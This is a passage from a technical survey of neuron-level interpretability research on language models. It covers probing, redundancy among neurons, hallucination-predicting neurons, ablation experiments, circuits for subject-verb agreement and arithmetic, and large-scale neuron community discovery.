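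A large enough random set of *k* neurons did about as well as the *k* directions along which the layer's activations varied most. This may be partly because each of these directions involves many neurons, so almost any sizeable set contains some usable information about all of them.

The number of neurons a probe needs depends on the distinctions it has to make. To keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy, ResNet50 needed a random 10% of its neurons for ten kinds of object, 50% for a hundred kinds, and 80% for 102 kinds of flower. But 10% was also enough for 37 breeds of cat and dog, so the number of categories is not the only factor. Dropping neurons also lowered accuracy more for some categories than for others, even when the average stayed high. A neuron that seems unnecessary for one set of labels may therefore be needed for another.

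### Redundant and irrelevant neurons

A neuron outside the sufficient set may duplicate information in the set, or it may be unrelated to the property. Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, looked for duplicates in BERT and XLNet without using labels. They recorded the values of each model's 9,984 neurons (output dimensions) on about 44,000 tokens and calculated the correlation between every pair. They then grouped neurons that were strongly correlated, whether positively or negatively, and kept one at random from each group.

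The researchers used these reduced sets to train classifiers for 11 tasks. Four were the word-labelling tasks that Durrani and colleagues used, including semantic tagging. The other seven were sentence-level tasks from GLUE, most of them about meaning. Average accuracy did not fall when they removed 85% of BERT's dimensions or 92% of XLNet's.

The removed neurons were not exact copies of the ones kept. At the setting that removed 85% of neurons, the method could group neurons whose average correlation was only about 0.3, and a neuron with that correlation to another accounts for 9% of its variation. The experiment therefore shows that the classifiers could do without the removed neurons, not that each one contained the same information as the neuron kept from its group. A random 15% might have done nearly as well, given how well 5% did in the 2023 experiment.

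With a much stricter setting, about 95% of the groups contained only neurons from the same or neighbouring layers, which supports the view that a total over all 13 layers includes many near-duplicates.

Entire layers can be redundant in this sense. On some of the word-labelling tasks, as many as 11 of BERT's 13 layers each came within 1% of the all-layer accuracy on its own. A sufficient set may therefore include very few neurons from a layer that could have done the task alone.

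For each task, Dalvi and colleagues ranked the neurons with an elastic net and looked for the smallest set that kept at least 97% of the full accuracy.

| Task | About | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic tags | meaning | 330 | 290 |
| Whether two questions mean the same | meaning | 10 | 20 |
| Sentiment of a film review | meaning | 30 | 70 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | meaning | 320 | 400 |
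| Parts of speech | grammar | 290 | 280 |
| Chunking | grammar | 750 | 660 |

The sentence-level counts come from models trained further on those tasks, so some of the counts are small for the reason already given for GLUE. The largest set in the table is 7.5% of the neurons, and the researchers conclude that at least 92% are redundant for any one task. But they count a neuron as redundant either if it is irrelevant to the task or if it carries information the probe already has. The 92% therefore can't be used to estimate how many neurons carry no information about a property.

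### Good probes with bad rankings

The size of a sufficient set also depends on the probe that tests it, because a good classifier can compensate for badly chosen neurons and a poor one can fail even with well-chosen neurons. To separate the quality of the classifier from the quality of the ranking, Antverg and Belinkov tested both the linear and the Gaussian probe on seven orderings of the neurons: the rankings from the linear, Gaussian and Probeless methods, the reverse of each, and a random order. They used only grammatical labels.

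In just under half of their 156 combinations of language, property and layer, the top neurons of every ranking did better than random neurons, and random neurons did better than the bottom neurons of every ranking, as expected. In another group, once the sets were large enough, the Gaussian probe did better with random or even deliberately bad neurons than the linear probe did with its own best ones. In the rest, a linear probe with badly ranked neurons did better than a Gaussian probe with well-ranked ones.

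The Gaussian probe's advantage came partly from memorising which words had which labels. Most combinations involving parts of speech were in the group where it did exceptionally well. Many parts of speech, such as pronouns and determiners, contain only a few common words, so memorising them helps a lot. Beyond a certain number of neurons, the linear probe had higher selectivity whichever ranking it used.

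Neuron counts from different probes can't be compared directly. If a flexible probe needs 30 neurons and a linear one needs 100, the flexible probe may just be better at extracting or memorising labels. Comparing different neurons with the same probe is more informative. When Antverg and Belinkov did this, the probe usually did better with top-ranked neurons than with random ones, and better with random ones than with bottom-ranked ones. The rankings were imperfect, but they tended to put more informative neurons first.

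### How far ranking methods agree

If only a few neurons carry a property, different ranking methods should find them. Fan and colleagues tested this with six methods: Probeless, Mu and Andreas's overlap score, the Gaussian search, and linear probes with an absolute-value penalty, a squared penalty or both.

The overlap between two methods is the number of neurons both selected divided by the number that either selected. Two sets of 50 neurons with 20 in common contain 80 distinct neurons, so their overlap is 20/80, or 0.25. For parts of speech in BERT, a method's average overlap with the others ranged from 0.09 for the Gaussian search to 0.27 for Probeless. Random selections averaged 0.02.

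Only the best-matching pairs of methods share over 60% of their top neurons, the figure the paper highlights. Probeless and the elastic net shared 66% in one layer, and the elastic net and the absolute-value penalty shared 64%. The squared penalty, used alone, never shared more than 29% with any other method.

Redundancy could explain why the two penalties select such different neurons, since only the squared penalty spreads weight over correlated neurons. Both sets can be useful for prediction even if they share few neurons.

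Fan and colleagues compared Probeless with a combined ranking in BERT. For semantic tags, it scored between 0.45 and 0.50, close to its scores for parts of speech. The methods therefore agree on some neurons for semantic tags too, far more than they would by chance.

However, agreement does not show that the other neurons are empty. A neuron can rank near the top of every list because its signal is slightly stronger than those of hundreds of others. Similar methods can also agree because they share a bias. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods could dominate the vote and make a different but equally good selection look poor.

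### Hallucination neurons as a test of uniqueness

Some of the smallest recent counts are for neurons that predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. The label marks whether an answer is correct, not what its words mean, so hallucination is not a semantic property. But researchers find these neurons with the same kind of sparse probe they use for meaning, and they have tested more thoroughly than usual whether the selected neurons are unique.

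Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six models with 4 to 70 billion parameters in *H-Neurons*. They measured each hidden neuron's contribution to the output of its feed-forward block while the model answered trivia questions. They trained a linear probe with an L1 penalty to separate true answers from false ones, and kept the neurons with positive weights. These made up 0.001% to 0.035% of each model's hidden neurons.

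Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, re-examined the claim using Google's Gemma 3 4B and a medical version, MedGemma 4B, each with 348,160 hidden neurons. To get clear labels, they had each model answer every question ten times and kept only those it always got right or always got wrong. The questions came from TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine).

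In the main runs on Gemma 3 4B, the probe kept nine neurons for TriviaQA (AUC 0.811), eight for BioASQ (0.974) and four for NQ-Open (0.628). A handful of neurons can therefore predict false biomedical answers very well but false answers to search questions only poorly. Cavus and colleagues report larger gains than Gao and colleagues did in the original study, but the figures are not directly comparable. Cavus and colleagues subtracted 0.5, the AUC for guessing, while Gao and colleagues subtracted the accuracy of a probe on random neurons.

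Cavus and colleagues propose running five checks before claiming to have located a property in particular neurons. The table shows the three checks that concern a single dataset. For TriviaQA, they used a separate run that selected ten neurons.

| Check | Sign of a problem | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected one | over 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
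| Average overlap between selections from resampled data | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Selected neurons that also rank at the top with a squared penalty | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

All three checks point to a problem on every dataset. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close counterpart among those the probe had dropped. The probe probably selected some of the 19 over their counterparts because of small chance differences in the data. This would explain why the selections changed when the researchers resampled the training examples.

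Cavus and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are rules of thumb. An overlap of 0.47 means that two sets of ten share six or seven neurons, which would be practically impossible by chance among 348,160 neurons. The correlation check also lacks a baseline. If most hidden neurons have a counterpart with a correlation above 0.7, then finding one for a selected neuron reveals little about that neuron.

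Another check is to compare the selected neurons across datasets and models. In Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four selected neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. One neuron in layer 16 was selected for both TriviaQA and BioASQ in Gemma and for BioASQ in MedGemma, so it may play a more general role.

The probes worked across datasets even when they used different neurons. The probe trained on NQ-Open had an AUC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although it shared no neurons with the probe trained on BioASQ. This is direct evidence that neurons outside a sufficient set can carry useful information about the same property.

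The remaining check is whether changing the selected neurons affects the model more than changing random ones. Setting Gemma's nine TriviaQA neurons to zero lowered its accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so the drop was one percentage point larger for the selected neurons. Cavus and colleagues call the effect statistically significant, but their test compared zeroing the selected neurons with leaving the model unchanged, not with zeroing random neurons.

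Other studies also suggest that the selected neurons are not a unique set. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) retrained probes with different random seeds on five models and six subjects. The selected sets had an average overlap of 0.467, almost the same as Cavus and colleagues found for TriviaQA. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as evidence of a real signal, while Cavus and colleagues treat it as a warning. Both readings are reasonable because the overlap is far above chance but too low to identify one definitive set.

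Vaddi and Vaddi's probes had an average AUC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on but only 0.563 on others. Transfer between question sets succeeded in Gemma, and the difference may be due to the data Vaddi and Vaddi used. Their subjects included the sentiment of financial news and security flaws in code, and they counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. A neuron that signals uncertainty about a trivia answer might not be active when a model overlooks a bug.

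For medical hallucinations, *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) compared selected neurons with random sets of the same size. The random sets had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.86 in the four comparisons. A high score from a selected set is therefore weak evidence of localisation unless the researcher also reports how random sets score.

### Why the top-ranked neurons still matter

Randomly chosen neurons often do well, but the best-ranked ones usually do better when the sets are small. Fan and colleagues trained new linear probes on different numbers of BERT's output dimensions to recognise parts of speech, a grammatical property. Half of the examples had the target part of speech, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

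| How they chose the neurons | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe with a squared penalty | 95% | 97% | 98% | 98% |
| Probe with an absolute-value penalty | 93% | 95% | 95% | 96% |
| Probeless | 92% | 94% | 95% | 96% |
| Mu and Andreas's overlap score | 91% | 93% | 94% | 95% |
| Random | 81% | 86% | 89% | 92% |

It took 100 random neurons to match the top 30 from Probeless. A linear probe may favour rankings that came from linear probes, but Probeless and the overlap score use no probe and also clearly beat random selection.

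The hallucination neurons have a similar advantage. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on TriviaQA, they were 14 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the same number of random neurons in all six models. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the hallucination neurons scored 76.9% and the random ones 62.0%. The advantage also held on two other sets of real questions. The only exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about invented things, where the selected neurons scored 43.1% and the random ones 50.6%.

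These results show that some neurons are better predictors than others and that a ranking can find many of them. In Gurnee and colleagues' sparse probes, too, one well-chosen hidden neuron outperformed eight random ones.

But strong neurons can exist alongside a large amount of information in the rest. Suppose ten of the 768 neurons separate two word senses by 1.5 standard deviations, and the other 758 separate them by only 0.2. If the neurons vary independently and the probe weights them in the best way, its accuracy is Φ of the square root of the summed squares of half of each separation:

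$$\text{top ten: } \Phi\left(\sqrt{10 \times 0.75^2}\right) = 99.1\% \qquad \text{other 758: } \Phi\left(\sqrt{758 \times 0.1^2}\right) = 99.7\%$$

Ten of the weak neurons reach only 62%, 37 points below the top ten. An intrinsic probing study would correctly report that 1.3% of the neurons are sufficient and much better than a random set. Yet the other 98.7% together contain slightly more information than the top ten. The researcher would discover this only by leaving out the top ten and training a new probe on the rest.

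## Experiments that remove or change neurons

Even if a new probe finds information about a property in the neurons outside a sufficient set, the model may not use that information. Suppose two output dimensions each separate the two senses of "bank", but every later layer gives the second one a weight of zero. A probe could predict the sense from either dimension, but changing the second would not change the model's output. To find out what a model uses, researchers change neurons while it runs and measure the effect on its predictions.

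### Shifting activations in multilingual BERT

Antverg and Belinkov tested the linear, Gaussian and Probeless rankings in this way on multilingual BERT, using grammatical properties in English, Spanish and French. In each sentence, they changed the top-ranked output dimensions of every word that had the property. They then ran the remaining layers and recorded which word the model predicted in each position.

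Setting dimensions to zero had surprisingly little effect. In most cases, about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, could be zeroed before the model made more errors. With 600 to 700 dimensions zeroed, it made many errors, but most were predictions of meaningless punctuation. This may be because zeroing removes the evidence for one tense without adding evidence for another, so there is little reason to expect "sleeps" to become "slept".

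A second method, which they call translation, moves each chosen neuron *i* from the average for its current label *z* towards the average for another label *z′*:

$$h_i' = h_i + \alpha_i\,\bigl(q_i(z') - q_i(z)\bigr)$$

Here *q* is the same average that Probeless uses. The coefficient α falls from 8 for the highest-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. If the top neuron averages 0.2 for the present tense and 0.5 for the past, the method turns a present-tense verb into a past-tense one by adding 8 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.4 to that neuron. Antverg and Belinkov chose 8 because smaller values changed too few words and larger ones caused too many unrelated errors.

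A change counted as successful only if the model kept the word and changed the property. For tense, turning "makes" into "made" was a success, but turning it into "make" or "prepared" was not. The table gives the success rate where it levelled off, with the number of shifted dimensions in brackets.

| Property and layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
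| English tense, layer 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number, layer 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number, layer 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender, layer 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
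| Spanish gender, layer 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

Shifting worked far better than zeroing. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting the 50 dimensions Probeless ranked highest succeeded 37% of the time. Zeroing the same 50 succeeded 0% of the time and caused errors in only 1% of predictions.

Probeless usually did worst in the probing tests, but here it never needed more dimensions than the other rankings and had the highest success rate in five of the nine rows. Redundancy could explain this, because changing the model's prediction may require shifting most of the neurons that duplicate each other. Probeless ranks all of these neurons near the top, while the Gaussian search skips most of them.

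But the test also favours Probeless, because Probeless ranks neurons by the difference between two averages and translation moves each neuron in proportion to that same difference. For a property with two labels, no other set of the same size moves the representation as far as the one Probeless picks, so some of its advantage may come from making a bigger change. This problem affects the comparison between the other two rankings less. The linear ranking beat the Gaussian one in eight of the nine rows, although the Gaussian ranking had been better for probing with small sets. So the neurons that best predict a property are not always the best ones for changing it.

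Shifting the neurons that Probeless selected also caused more errors of other kinds, so the model probably uses them for other properties too. In XLM-R, the linear ranking did about as well as Probeless, and the Gaussian ranking again did worse.

### Necessity, sufficiency and replacement values

A necessity test removes a set of neurons. If the predictions change a lot, the set was necessary. A sufficiency test keeps the set and removes the other neurons in some part of the model. If the predictions stay much the same, the set was sufficient. This standard of sufficiency is stricter than the one in probing, because the model's later layers have to work with the remaining neurons without retraining.

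A set of neurons can be sufficient for a task without being necessary, because another set may do the same job. If a task has two steps and a different set performs each, both sets are necessary but neither is sufficient.

The results also depend on how a neuron is removed. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5.2 after a plural subject and 4.8 after a singular one. Mean ablation sets it to its average, 5, which erases the difference and changes little else. Zero ablation lowers it by about 5, and most of the resulting damage is unrelated to grammatical number. Arora and colleagues mainly used mean ablation because setting neurons to zero can produce activations the model would never normally have. The two methods are almost equivalent for a neuron whose activation is nearly always close to zero.

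Mean ablation has its own bias when the researcher averages over sentences built on one template, because the averages preserve everything those sentences share. The neurons under test then have to supply only what differs between the sentences, so the sufficient set may be smaller than with zero ablation.

### Hidden neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, small sets of components that account for a behaviour. Their main test was subject-verb agreement. For example, the model should continue "The athlete that the managers" with "like" rather than "likes". For each of four sentence patterns, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, then tested them on 40 more pairs.

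Their measure *m* is how much higher the model scores the correct verb form than the wrong one. They then compared the intact model *M*, the model with only the circuit *C* intact, and the model with every neuron under study at its average value (∅):

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Completeness uses the same formula, but with the circuit ablated and everything else intact. It tests whether the circuit is necessary, whereas faithfulness tests whether it is sufficient. Despite the name, a lower completeness value is better. If *m* is 6 for the intact model, 1 with all the neurons ablated, 5.8 with only the circuit intact and 1.2 with only the circuit ablated, then faithfulness is 4.8/5 = 0.96 and completeness is 0.2/5 = 0.04.

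To choose the neurons, Arora and colleagues estimated how much each contributes to *m*. For each neuron, they multiplied the change in activation between the two sentences of a pair by the effect that a small change in activation would have on *m*. Their best method, RelP, calculates this effect on a simplified version of the model in which linear approximations replace the nonlinear steps. They ran the final tests on the original model.

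About 200 of the model's 458,752 hidden neurons (0.04%) were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The same neuron at two positions in the sentence counts as two, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. The count also leaves out the attention modules, which have to carry information about the subject to the position of the verb.

Circuits made of the same feed-forward blocks' output dimensions had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made of their hidden neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because hidden neurons have a privileged basis and the block's outputs do not. A single hidden neuron can add to all 4,096 output dimensions, so capturing its effect may take thousands of those dimensions.

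How neurons compare with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features depends on the selection method. With integrated gradients, an older technique that averages over several steps between the two sentences, circuits of hidden neurons were somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. With RelP, they were about the same size. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the original model. An SAE only approximates the model's activations, so the researchers had to include the approximation error as an extra component in the SAE circuits.

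A circuit with few neurons can still be complex. When Arora and colleagues removed connections between neurons instead of whole neurons, the circuit needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In a test about meaning from the same paper, Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer "Austin", the model has to connect Dallas with Texas and Texas with its capital.

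For the Dallas question, 257 hidden neurons, or 0.06% of the total, each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined score of the model's five most likely next tokens. The researchers picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capitals, states, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 to see how the answer changed.

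Intervening on any group of neurons except the one for states could change the model's top answer. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name a different state's capital, so those neurons affect which state the model represents but not whether it answers with a capital. For most of the 50 questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 was enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

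This is good evidence that the model uses neurons with recognisable meanings, but the group names are approximate. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and picked a suitable factor for each group. Their experiment shows that these neurons influence the answer, but it doesn't show that they would be enough to produce it on their own.

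Shone and Dunlap found that many neurons usually have to change before a model gets a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so a model can store a fact using many neurons that each have a readable meaning. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Neurons in different layers could therefore substitute for one another, which would explain why changing a few has so little effect.

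### Months that the model adds as numbers

Answering a question about meaning can also depend on neurons that represent something else. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B ordinary addition problems and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?"

First, they trained a method to find a few directions in the residual stream that carry the answer, meaning directions that would change the answer correctly when copied from one prompt to another. They then selected the hidden neurons in layer 18 whose outputs pointed strongly in those directions. They found 28 for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All but one of the neurons selected for the other three tasks were also among the 28 for addition.

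Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced the model's accuracy on additions from 95% to 24%. Zeroing all the other hidden neurons in layer 18 reduced accuracy only to 86%, mostly because of errors on sums of two large numbers. Both tests left the other 31 layers intact. So the 28 neurons, 0.2% of those in the layer, were necessary and nearly sufficient for the layer's contribution to addition.

To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the representation from questions about months into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and the copying never made it more likely to name a month.

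The activation of each of the 28 neurons repeats as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For example, one neuron responds when an even and an odd number add up to an odd number, and another when two even numbers add up to an even one. Zeroing just these two shifted probability from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers.

The selected neurons are therefore used for arithmetic, even when the question is about months. A researcher who had tested only months might have called them "month neurons", although they have the same function for hours and plain numbers.

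### Neuron communities from ten million prompts

These studies all began with a task people chose. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead looked for groups of hidden neurons that Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly uses together. They took ten million prompts, mainly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they estimated every neuron's influence on the next word and kept the five most influential neurons in each of the first 30 layers.

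They then linked neurons that appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and divided the resulting network into communities with a standard clustering algorithm. They kept communities of up to 128 neurons. They treated 17 "always on" neurons separately because these were among the most influential on more than a fifth of prompts.

Shilov and colleagues tested the communities on another ten million prompts. They measured the effect of each ablation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's original probabilities *p* for the next word and the new ones *p′*:

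$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{w} p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{p'(w)}$$

The divergence is zero if nothing changes. If the model was certain of a word and the ablation cuts its probability to 50%, the divergence is about 0.7 (using natural logarithms). If the probability falls only to 82%, it is about 0.2. A community explains the contribution of a set of layers to a prediction if it passes three tests:

| Test | What the researchers set to zero in those layers | Required divergence |
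|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | the community | at least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | all hidden neurons except the always-on ones | at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | all hidden neurons except the community and the always-on ones | at most 0.2 |

Without the layer test, any group of neurons could seem sufficient, because removing nearly everything in layers the model doesn't need for a prompt has no effect. Keeping the always-on neurons avoids some of the general damage that zero ablation can cause.

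### Six neurons for words after "an"

One community of six neurons makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel sound after "an". Each neuron is in a different layer between layers 2 and 14. Those six layers contain 86,016 hidden neurons in total.

On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons produced a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. When the researchers kept only these six neurons and four always-on neurons in the six layers, the median divergence was 0.053. Removing everything except the always-on neurons gave a divergence of 3.15, less than removing the six alone. Perhaps the other neurons in those layers make words that don't fit "an" more likely, and the six normally outweigh them.

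This example is about grammar and sound rather than meaning. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential". Without the six neurons, it is "crucial", which means nearly the same but can't follow "an".

The six neurons can largely replace each other. Shilov and colleagues tried all 64 combinations of them on 100 prompts, after removing all other neurons in the six layers except the always-on ones.

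| Community neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The researchers call this redundant voting. The neurons promote the same result with different strengths, and the result still occurs as long as enough of them contribute. A researcher who removed the six neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them matters, including the one in layer 14, which produces most of the effect on its own. The small effect of deleting single context neurons in large Pythia models could have a similar cause.

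Some communities are less robust. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

### How much the communities explain

At least one community passed the tests on 10.3% of the new prompts, where passing required explaining the contribution of at least one layer. A single community explained at least four layers on 8.7% of prompts and at least twelve on 3.3%. Communities of at most 16 neurons explained at least one layer on 6.7% of prompts.

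Some of this coverage is due to chance, because the researchers tested thousands of communities on many combinations of layers. In a smaller experiment with one million prompts, the real communities covered 9.9%. When the researchers shuffled neurons between communities within each layer, keeping the sizes the same, coverage fell to 2.9%. The real communities therefore do much better than chance, but 10.3% probably overstates how often the method finds a genuine group.

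Shilov and colleagues used a language model to sort 5,281 of the communities by what they do. The last column shows the share of prompts that these communities explain.

| Type | Share of communities | Share of explained prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing or promoting a particular word | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing parts of words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
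| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |

Topic communities, such as those for the vocabulary of football or abstract algebra, most clearly involve meaning. They are three times as numerous as grammar communities but explain only a fifth as many prompts. The communities in this table come from a single setting of the clustering algorithm, which covered 5.7% of all test prompts, so topic communities explain about 0.2% of all prompts. A few other types also involve meaning, such as "common phrases", which includes choices between near-synonyms, and "retrieval", which includes recalling facts. The researchers acknowledge that the labels are approximate.

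### Prompts without a community

The other 89.7% of prompts don't show that the model spreads most of its computation over many neurons, because the method could miss a small group. Shilov and colleagues note that the ten million prompts may contain too few examples of a behaviour, or that the clustering may split up its neurons. With any one setting, the algorithm also puts each neuron in only one community, even if the neuron has several uses.

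The estimates of influence are imperfect too. The researchers checked them against the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found in layer 18. The 40 neurons with the highest estimated influence included 14 of the 15 for weekdays but only 17 of the 28 for addition.

Meaning may be especially hard to find with this method for two reasons. First, the researchers examined and changed neurons only at the last token of each prompt. In "the bank of the river was muddy", a model can resolve the sense of "bank" well before the end, using neurons at earlier positions. Second, many meanings are rare. While the word "an" appears constantly, a particular sense of an uncommon word may appear only a few times in ten million prompts.

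The necessity test also rejects some small groups because they have duplicates. If two separate communities in the same layers can each supply the topic of a text, removing either one changes little, so both fail the test. An uncovered prompt could therefore involve many neurons, a small group with a backup, or a small group that the search missed.

Shilov and colleagues suggest that training dedicates small groups of neurons to common behaviours that need a precise answer, like closing a bracket. If so, meaning may really be less concentrated than grammar. But they did not test this, and common behaviours are also the easiest for their method to find.

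### Keeping only the strongest activations

Six neurons can substitute for 86,016 only because the other 26 layers still work and the test covers one kind of prediction. A model needs many more neurons for everything it does on a token.

Tigges and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. On each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 hidden neurons in each layer's selected experts and set the rest to zero. This removed 92.2% of those neurons and raised prediction error by 2.9%. They did not change the shared expert, which processes every token. According to inneratom-ai, counting it raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed for the same rise in error to 12%.

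inneratom-ai then applied the 2.9% limit to 23 models. The smallest Gemma 3 model, with 270 million parameters, needed 37.9% of its hidden neurons on each token, or about 14,000. The largest, with 27 billion, needed 21.5%, or about 286,000. These tests include everything that helps to predict the next word, so the counts combine meaning with grammar, spelling and formatting.

Tigges and colleagues also used ablation to test whether their descriptions of neurons capture what the model uses. They removed a neuron and had a language model estimate its strong activations from the description alone. The estimates repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This test links a neuron's description to its effect more directly than a probe can, although a good description may still be about punctuation or grammar instead of meaning.
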